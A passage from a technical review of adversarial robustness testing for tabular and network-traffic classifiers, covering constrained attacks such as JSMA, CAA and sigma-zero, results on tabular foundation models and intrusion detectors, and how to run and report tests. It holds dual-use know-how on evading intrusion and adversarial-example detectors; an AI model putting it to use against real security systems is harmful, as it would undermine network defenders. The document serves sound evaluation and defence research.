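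The network's 77% accuracy is a separate problem. A network that misses 39% of attacks has poorly placed class boundaries, and many of the attacks it detects may lie close to them. AJSMA would then need only small changes to make the network miss those attacks too. The random-restriction experiment partly avoids this problem because it used records that the network classified with high confidence, but it can't make up for the small number of remote-intrusion records, which were only 17 of the 317.

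### Tabular foundation models

Newer tests cover more accurate classifiers and data other than NSL-KDD. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two models trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. These models classify a new record by using labelled records from the user's data as context, without further training.

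The experiments used CAPGD, which applies a repair step after every iteration, and CAA, which runs CAPGD and then a slower genetic search. Both attacks had to satisfy hand-written constraints on three datasets: consumer loans (28 features, 9 constraints), phishing addresses (63 features, 14 constraints) and intensive-care patients (186 features, 31 constraints). The attacker knew the model and its context.

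The table gives the percentage of positive-class records that each model classified correctly before and after CAA. The positive class is the one of interest in each dataset. STG and TabNet are conventional neural networks for tabular data, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
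| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |

The phishing results suggest that constrained attacks can also work on good classifiers. TabPFNv2 recognised 97.1% of the positive class before the attack and 25.2% after it.

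All models faced the same constraints, so they can't explain why STG kept most of its accuracy on the loan data while TabNet lost practically all of it. Djilani and colleagues describe the foundation models as significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. That is true compared with STG, but TabNet did worse than the foundation models on all three datasets.

Measured robustness again depended on the choice of attack. TabICL classified 82.9% of the phishing records correctly after CAPGD alone but 20.2% after CAA, so a tester who had stopped at CAPGD would have thought the model quite robust.

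Search effort mattered more than the permitted distance in some cases. Doubling the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference except on the intensive-care data. Increasing the genetic search from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the remaining accuracy of both foundation models on the phishing data, but had no meaningful effect on the loan data. A low success rate after a short search may therefore be due more to the short search than to the constraints.

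Transfer between models varied much more than the averages from 2020 suggest. On the loan data, examples made for VIME, another neural network, reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, about as low as the direct attack did. On the phishing data, TabPFNv2's accuracy was still 90.0% on examples made for VIME.

Djilani and colleagues also tried to protect the foundation models by replacing records in the context with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels. Using CAA to make these versions raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans, from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing and from 30.8% to 51.5% on intensive care. Its results on unaltered records hardly changed. When they used the weaker CAPGD instead, the protected model reached 42.0% on loans against CAPGD but only 14.7% against CAA. A defence can therefore look successful because it was tested only against the attack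 used to build it.

### Network classifiers in 2026

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks that separate benign from malicious traffic, using UNSW-NB15 and two newer datasets, CICIDS2017 and CICDDoS2019. The attack had full access to the classifier and used a generative model to keep altered records close to real traffic. It aimed its adversarial changes at 16 of 39 features on UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 on CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 on CICDDoS2019.

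The attack's success rate was up to 29.93% higher than those of three standard attacks, including PGD. This is the largest difference, so the typical advantage may be smaller.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the altered records through adversarial-example detectors and measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial record as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Compared with the standard attacks, the new attack lowered the AUC by up to 0.267 for one detector and 0.534 for another. Staying close to real data can therefore help an attack evade a detector as well as the classifier, at least on these datasets.

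These results are weaker evidence about hard constraints. Kumar and colleagues chose to alter features that correlate weakly with the rest, but weakly correlated features can still depend on each other. For example, the shortest packet in a flow can never be longer than the average packet, however weakly the two values correlate across the dataset. A record that breaks this rule can still look ordinary, so the reported success rates may include records that no network could produce.

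## Running and reporting a robustness test

Most faults in a robustness test leave a success rate that looks normal, so the tester has to check for them at every step. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Common error | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the constraints | Trusting every rule that an algorithm learned from the data | The rules reject genuine records |
| 2. Set the permitted moves for each feature | Using one θ for all columns | Fractions in yes/no columns, or failed attacks that changed nothing |
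| 3. Sweep θ and the budget | Lowering θ but keeping the iteration limit | Success falls with θ, and failed runs stop with features still in mid-range |
| 4. Run several attacks | Relying on JSMA | Another attack fools the classifier on records where JSMA failed |
| 5. Decode to original units and check validity | Checking only the scaled columns | Values such as 7.4 logins, or byte counts far above any in the training data |
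| 6. Query the classifier again | Counting successes from inside the attack | The success rate drops when the classifier receives the decoded records |
| 7. Report | Leaving out the denominator | The success rate and the accuracy under attack do not add up to 100%, and nobody can tell why |

### Checks before the first attack

A tester can find some faults before running any attack by decoding unmodified records, encoding them again and checking that the classifier's predictions all stay the same. If 2% of them change, the conversion itself will later turn some failed attacks into successes or some successful ones into failures.

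The constraint checks should also accept nearly all genuine records. Silva and colleagues treat a categorical feature as invalid if none of its columns holds 1, but this can reject genuine records. Some testers omit one column per categorical feature because the others determine its value, so a record in the omitted category has 0 in all of that feature's remaining columns.

For the sweep, θ should be a whole number of original units, for example 1, 2 and 5 failed logins, with the full remaining range as the largest step. Budgets of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 features would suit an attacker who controls few fields. The tester should set the iteration limit separately, raising it until doubling it no longer changes the result.

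An attacker with white-box access can try every θ on every record, so it is fair to count the attack as successful on a record if any θ works. But a comparison between two attacks is fair only if both get the same number of attempts.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to evaluate robustness. A tester can try to prove that no change below a certain size fools the classifier, which is difficult and usually requires approximations, or run attacks and look for the smallest change that succeeds. An attack that succeeds by changing five features shows that five are enough, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed with five, or even two.

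The gap can be large for JSMA. Carlini and Wagner compared it with their ℓ0 attack on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and counted an attack as successful no matter how many changes it made. The table shows the average number of changes for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest.

| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
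|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Nearly every attempt succeeded, so the attacks would have looked equally good by success rate alone. But for a random target class, JSMA made roughly three to eight times as many changes as the other attack. For the hardest class on MNIST, JSMA on logits needed 180 changes on average, well above the 2015 budget of 112. A tester using that budget would probably have recorded many of these images as resistant, although the other attack needed only 33 changes on average.

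Neither version of JSMA was better throughout. Probabilities led to fewer changes on MNIST, and logits usually did on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner list a 0% success rate on ImageNet for both versions of JSMA. They assigned this figure because the search over pairs of pixels was too large to run, and they found that success "falls off dramatically" without it. Their own attack always succeeded, changing 48 pixels on average for an untargeted attack and 410 for a random target class. A tester whose attack runs out of time or memory should report it as not run, because a 0% success rate implies robustness that nobody measured.

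### How defensive distillation seemed to stop JSMA

Defensive distillation is the best-known case in which a network looked robust because JSMA failed. In this method, a second network learns from a first, and both train with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature *T*. The second network then runs with *T* = 1. Since it learned to give suitable outputs after this division, its logits are about *T* times as large as usual.

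In the original tests on MNIST, which used JSMA on probabilities, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at *T* = 1 to 24% at *T* = 5 and 0.5% at *T* = 100. Suppose the target's logit normally trails by 5, which gives the target a probability of about 0.7%. If the logits are 100 times as large, it trails by 500, and *e*⁻⁵⁰⁰ is so small that a 32-bit number rounds it to zero. The derivatives also become zero, so no feature has a positive score and JSMA cannot select any. To detect this fault, a tester can count the records whose saliency map is all zeros.

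JSMA on logits avoids the rounding, but Carlini and Wagner report that it also failed on distilled networks. They blame the weight it gives to very unlikely classes, a flaw they say distillation magnifies. This explanation is incomplete, because if distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, α and β would each grow 100 times and every score 10,000 times, leaving the ranking unchanged. The logits must also have changed relative to one another. JSMA on logits did work well against distilled networks in tests by Wiyatno and Xu, although for targeted attacks they counted only the easiest class.

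The distilled networks were still easy to fool. Carlini and Wagner needed to change only 4.7% of the pixels on average with their modified JSMA. Their ℓ0 attack succeeded on every image. For a random target class, distillation raised the average number of pixels changed only from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

They also made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too. The same check works for other defences. If examples made for a different model fool a classifier that seems to resist direct attacks, the direct attacks are probably faulty.

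### Comparing 576 attacks

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues split known attacks into components and recombined them to find out which attacks a test should include.

| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss, the measure of error that the attack tries to increase | 4, including none |
| Saliency map | 3: JSMA's, DeepFool's or none |
| Distance that the attack tries to keep small | 3: ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
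| Random starting point | 2: yes or no |
| Change of variables that keeps features between 0 and 1 | 2: yes or no |
| Optimiser, the rule that turns derivatives into steps | 4 |

The combinations total 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The DeepFool attack steps towards the nearest class boundary. Its saliency map compares the current class only with the closest other class, whereas JSMA's map sums over all the other classes.

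Unlike the original JSMA, the version in this study is untargeted, changes single features instead of pairs, and can raise or lower each one. Sheatsley and colleagues found it at least as effective as the original.

One paper compared 192 ℓ0 attacks on MNIST by how much of the ℓ0 budget each needed to push the classifier's accuracy below 1%. JSMA ranked 30th in its tables and 32nd in its text, but the difference is immaterial because the attacks ranked 28th to 33rd were tied. JSMA needed 0.17 on a normalised scale, and the best attack needed 0.10.

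Sheatsley and colleagues blame JSMA's saliency map. Their full table of results makes it possible to check this by changing one component at a time:

| Version of JSMA | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.17 |
| With DeepFool's saliency map | 0.13 |
| With no saliency map | 0.12 |
| With the Adam optimiser and JSMA's own map | 0.13 |
| With the Adam optimiser and no map | 0.10 |

The optimiser mattered about as much as the saliency map. Adam adjusts each feature's step size using derivatives from earlier iterations, so part of JSMA's weakness comes from its fixed step.

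Attacks that started from a random point needed at least 0.60, because the random start changes almost every feature before the search begins. A tester who counts changed features should therefore turn the random start off.

### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

The budget needed to reach 1% accuracy is a crude measure. DeepFool brought accuracy down very quickly under ℓ2 but never quite below 1%, so it ranked among the complete failures. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore compared the attacks at every budget. Their reference is the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a theoretical attack that uses whichever of the 576 attacks leaves the lowest accuracy at budget *b*:

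$$\text{PEA}(b) = \min_{A}\ \text{accuracy under attack } A \text{ at budget } b.$$

An attack is better when the area between its accuracy curve and this bound is smaller. No single attack matched the bound at every budget. The bound depends on the attacks in the collection, so a new attack could still push accuracy below it.

A tester can apply the same idea to three or four attacks, and can make the test stricter by combining their results record by record. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on records 1 to 60 out of 100, and another on records 31 to 80. Choosing the better attack gives a success rate of 60%. Counting every record on which at least one attack succeeds gives 80%, which better reflects what an attacker who can try both could achieve.

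How well JSMA's saliency map worked depended on the data and the measure. When Sheatsley and colleagues compared otherwise identical attacks by area on Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool's map beat JSMA's in 66% of cases. For ℓ0 attacks on MNIST, they expect JSMA's map to do better than DeepFool's, although DeepFool's map needed a smaller budget to reach 1% accuracy. JSMA's map may work better at small budgets and worse on the last few images. On CIFAR-10, attacks with no map did about as well as attacks with JSMA's map against ordinary networks, but did better in 79% of cases against networks trained on adversarial examples.

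ℓ0 attacks ranked similarly on most of the seven datasets, including NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and collections of phishing and malware records, with CIFAR-10 the exception. JSMA's middling performance is therefore probably not specific to images.

Rankings also changed when the budget included computing time. Sheatsley and colleagues defined this budget as the distance plus θ times the running time, where θ sets the weight of time and is unrelated to JSMA's step size. On MNIST, the ℓ0 rankings with and without time had little in common. JSMA is slow in this comparison partly because it computes the full Jacobian.

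None of the 576 attacks had to obey domain constraints. The rankings could differ for records, where the validity check may reject most of the successes of an attack that changes features freely.

### Newer attacks that minimise the number of changes

Each change that JSMA makes is final, whereas newer ℓ0 attacks can reverse changes that turn out to be unnecessary. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search for the smallest number of changes with ordinary gradient descent. This is difficult because the ℓ0 distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all, so its derivative gives no guidance. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

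$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a feature, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Each of the attack's 1,000 iterations then runs as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives of a loss that combines the classifier's margin with the approximate number of changes.
2. Scale the derivatives so that the largest is 1, move all features accordingly and keep them between 0 and 1.
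3. Reset every feature whose total change is smaller than a threshold, initially 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold if the classifier is now wrong, and lower it otherwise.
5. Reduce the step size, which starts at 1.

The attack keeps the successful version with the fewest changes. Without the threshold, the smooth approximation would leave many tiny changes, each of which would add 1 to the true ℓ0 distance.

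Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 image classifiers, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet data, and compared it with 11 other sparse attacks. They report that it succeeded more often, made fewer changes and was more efficient than all of them, and that it reached 100% success whenever the budget was large enough. They used the same settings for every classifier, so the attack suits a tester who has no time to tune it.

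Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks, including Sparse-PGD, an ℓ0 attack that also uses derivatives, and gave both the same number of iterations. They gave Sparse-RS twice as many because it only queries the classifier and skips the backward pass. They do not list JSMA among the competitors, so their experiments do not show how many fewer changes σ-zero would need than JSMA.

σ-zero needs adapting for network records. The published version only keeps values between 0 and 1, so it can set a yes/no column to 0.4 or mark two protocols at once. It is also untargeted, so attacking a multi-class detector requires a loss that rewards the output "benign".

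An attack can also start from an input that already has the wrong class and move back towards the original, as one attack in Cinà and colleagues' comparison does. This starting point also provides a check on the attack's search. If only domain constraints apply and the budget is unlimited, the tester can replace any attack record with a real benign record that the classifier labels "benign". The replacement is both possible and misclassified as the tester intended, so a 100% success rate is achievable, and a lower rate means that the search is at fault.

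The number of features in which the two records differ is also an upper limit on the number of changes needed. However, the replacement record no longer describes an attack, so the check evaluates only the search, not the threat.

### Counting valid successes

The valid success rate counts a record only if it is misclassified and satisfies every constraint after decoding. In this example, the classifier labeled all the records correctly before the attack.

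| Group | Records |
|---|---|
| Attacked | 1,000 |
| Fooled the classifier before the validity check | 900 |
| Fooled it and obeyed every rule | 500 |
| Fooled it but broke a rule | 400 |
| Broke a rule, but still fooled it after repair | 150 |
| Valid successes | 500 + 150 = 650 |

The valid success rate is 65%, or 650 of 1,000 records. A rate of 90% would include impossible records, and 50% would leave out the 150 that the repair made usable. Dividing by 900 instead of 1,000 gives 72%, the share of apparent successes that passed the check, which describes the attack's output rather than the classifier.

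Some of the other 250 invalid records may have had no valid repair within the tester's limits, while others became valid but returned to the correct class. A better repair method might save records in both groups, so the report should give the number in each.

Carlini and Wagner provide a model for such a repair. Their attacks treat brightness as continuous, but a real pixel takes one of 256 whole values, so they rounded every image before counting successes. If rounding weakened an attack, they searched nearby whole values, changing one pixel at a time, and always made the attack work again. For records, if a repair restores the correct class, a similar search could continue through valid neighbours to find one that is misclassified. A solver that doesn't use the classifier's output would stop at the first valid record.

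A report has to state the denominator of each rate because several common measures sound alike. If a classifier is right on 1,000 of 1,250 test records and an attack on those 1,000 succeeds on 650, its accuracy falls from 80% to 28% (350 of 1,250). The classifier is still right on 35% of the attacked records (350 of 1,000), but that is not its accuracy on the test set. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the success rate and the accuracy under attack add up to 100% only if the tester attacks only correctly classified inputs.

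The misclassification rate that Silva and colleagues use counts every prediction that changes, without comparing it to the correct label, so it includes records that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right afterwards.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the test from the report. For a network dataset, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| θ in original units | 1 failed login; 115 bytes; one change of category |
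| Budget | 5 original features, with at most 200 iterations |
| ℓ0 distance | Median of 2 original features, or 3 encoded columns |
| Denominator | 1,000 correctly classified attack records out of 1,250 |
| Constraints | The full list, with domain and attacker constraints separate |
| Errors in the constraints | Share of genuine held-out records that the rules reject |
| Attacks | Names, versions, logits or probabilities, and any library defaults that the tester changed |

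The two ℓ0 figures differ because changing a protocol alters two columns but only one feature. Colour images have the same ambiguity. Carlini and Wagner normally count a changed pixel once, while JSMA counts each of the pixel's three colour values. Cinà and colleagues also count colour values, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features instead of 1,024.

Success should appear as a curve against the budget. The two classifiers below have the same success rate at 10 features, but very different weaknesses:

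| Features the attack may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against classifier A | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% | 65% |
| Success against classifier B | 40% | 55% | 62% | 64% | 65% |

An attacker who controls two fields would succeed 15% of the time against A and 55% of the time against B. Producing the curve takes little extra work, because the tester can compute every point from one run that saves the smallest successful change for each record. For constrained data, this must be the smallest *valid* change, so the tester has to check the validity of each candidate during the run.

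The average number of changes is a poor summary because it normally leaves out failures. Suppose an attack succeeds on eight of ten records with 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 changes, an average of 4.4. After a defence, it succeeds only on the four easiest records, with 2, 2, 3 and 3 changes. The average drops to 2.5, as though the classifier had become weaker. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by counting each failure as an infinite number of changes and reporting the median. The median then rises from 4.5 to infinity because the attack now fails on more than half of the records.

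The number of records limits the precision of every rate. With 1,000 records, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. With the 17 remote-intrusion records in the 2020 random-restriction experiment, a rate of 50% would have a margin of about 24 points. A report should therefore give the sample size for each rare class.

### When a valid record matches no real object

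A feature vector summarizes an object, such as a program or a series of packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) calls the set of real objects the problem space. A classifier can only convert objects to features, so an attacker who has found a suitable vector must still produce an object that matches it.

Sometimes no such object exists. Suppose a record describes two packets, with a shortest length of 100 bytes, a longest of 200 and an average of 180. This is impossible, because two packets of 100 and 200 bytes average 150. The same three lengths would be possible with five packets, one of 100 bytes and four of 200. Each value in the record is possible on its own, and the average lies between the shortest and longest lengths, so a set of rules would catch the error only if it linked all four features.

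Changing one feature of real traffic can also change others. An attacker who adds a packet to raise the byte count also raises the packet count and may alter the duration and the gaps between packets. The resulting record can differ from the one the attack computed, and the classifier may again recognise it as malicious.

Sheatsley and colleagues list several requirements from this line of research. The attacker must be able to make the change on the object itself, the object must keep its malicious behaviour, and the change must survive preprocessing. For instance, if a traffic monitor discards malformed packets, adding them does not change the features.

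In the most convincing test, the tester therefore alters the object, extracts its features again with the original software and queries the classifier with the new features. FENCE's final step works towards this, and Ben-Tov and colleagues did it on a small scale when they edited real phishing pages by hand. Such tests take much more effort than checking rules. Where they aren't feasible, the tester should describe the result as a success rate for feature vectors, not for real attacks.

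### Training on valid adversarial examples

Adversarial records from a robustness test can serve as training data if they carry their correct labels. The clearest evidence that this helps with constrained data comes from Djilani and colleagues, who achieved a large gain by placing valid adversarial examples in the context of TabPFNv2. On images, Papernot and colleagues and Combey and colleagues found smaller improvements, measured as drops in the attack's success rate.

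None of these experiments compared training on valid examples with training on impossible ones, so the benefit of validity itself is unknown. Validity plausibly helps, because impossible records teach the classifier about inputs it will never receive. But even a valid example can teach the classifier a false rule if the alteration has turned an attack into harmless traffic and the example is still labeled as an attack.

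Examples made with one attack can also protect a model against that attack but do little against others. On the loan data, examples made with CAPGD gave TabPFNv2 little protection against the stronger CAA. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore call for attacks that adapt to the defence.

Repeating the attacks that worked best before adversarial training is not enough. Sheatsley and colleagues trained networks on examples made with PGD and then ranked all 576 attacks again. In one ℓ2 comparison on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on the adversarially trained one. A tester who had kept only those ten would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

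### Rejecting records that break the rules

A filter in front of the classifier can reject impossible records. It works well against attacks that ignore constraints. With the rules from the 2021 experiments, it would have stopped up to 82% of PGD's records, but only about 10% of those from the Constrained Saliency Projection.

The valid success rate already accounts for a perfect filter, since it counts every rule-breaking record as a failure. In the worked example, adding such a filter would cut the original attack's success from 90% to 50%, but an attacker who repairs the records would still succeed 65% of the time. A filter can't enforce attacker constraints, because records that break only those constraints look like ordinary traffic.

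False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. On a network that produces a million records a day, the rules learned from NSL-KDD, with their 1.7% error rate, would raise about 17,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 altered records also arrived in a day and the filter caught 82% of them, fewer than one in twenty rejected records would come from an attacker.

Rules that follow from a protocol's definition avoid this problem. Genuine UDP records have no TCP flags, so rejecting UDP records that do have them won't block genuine traffic unless the recording software made a mistake. Using learned rules to flag records for inspection is safer than using them to block records.
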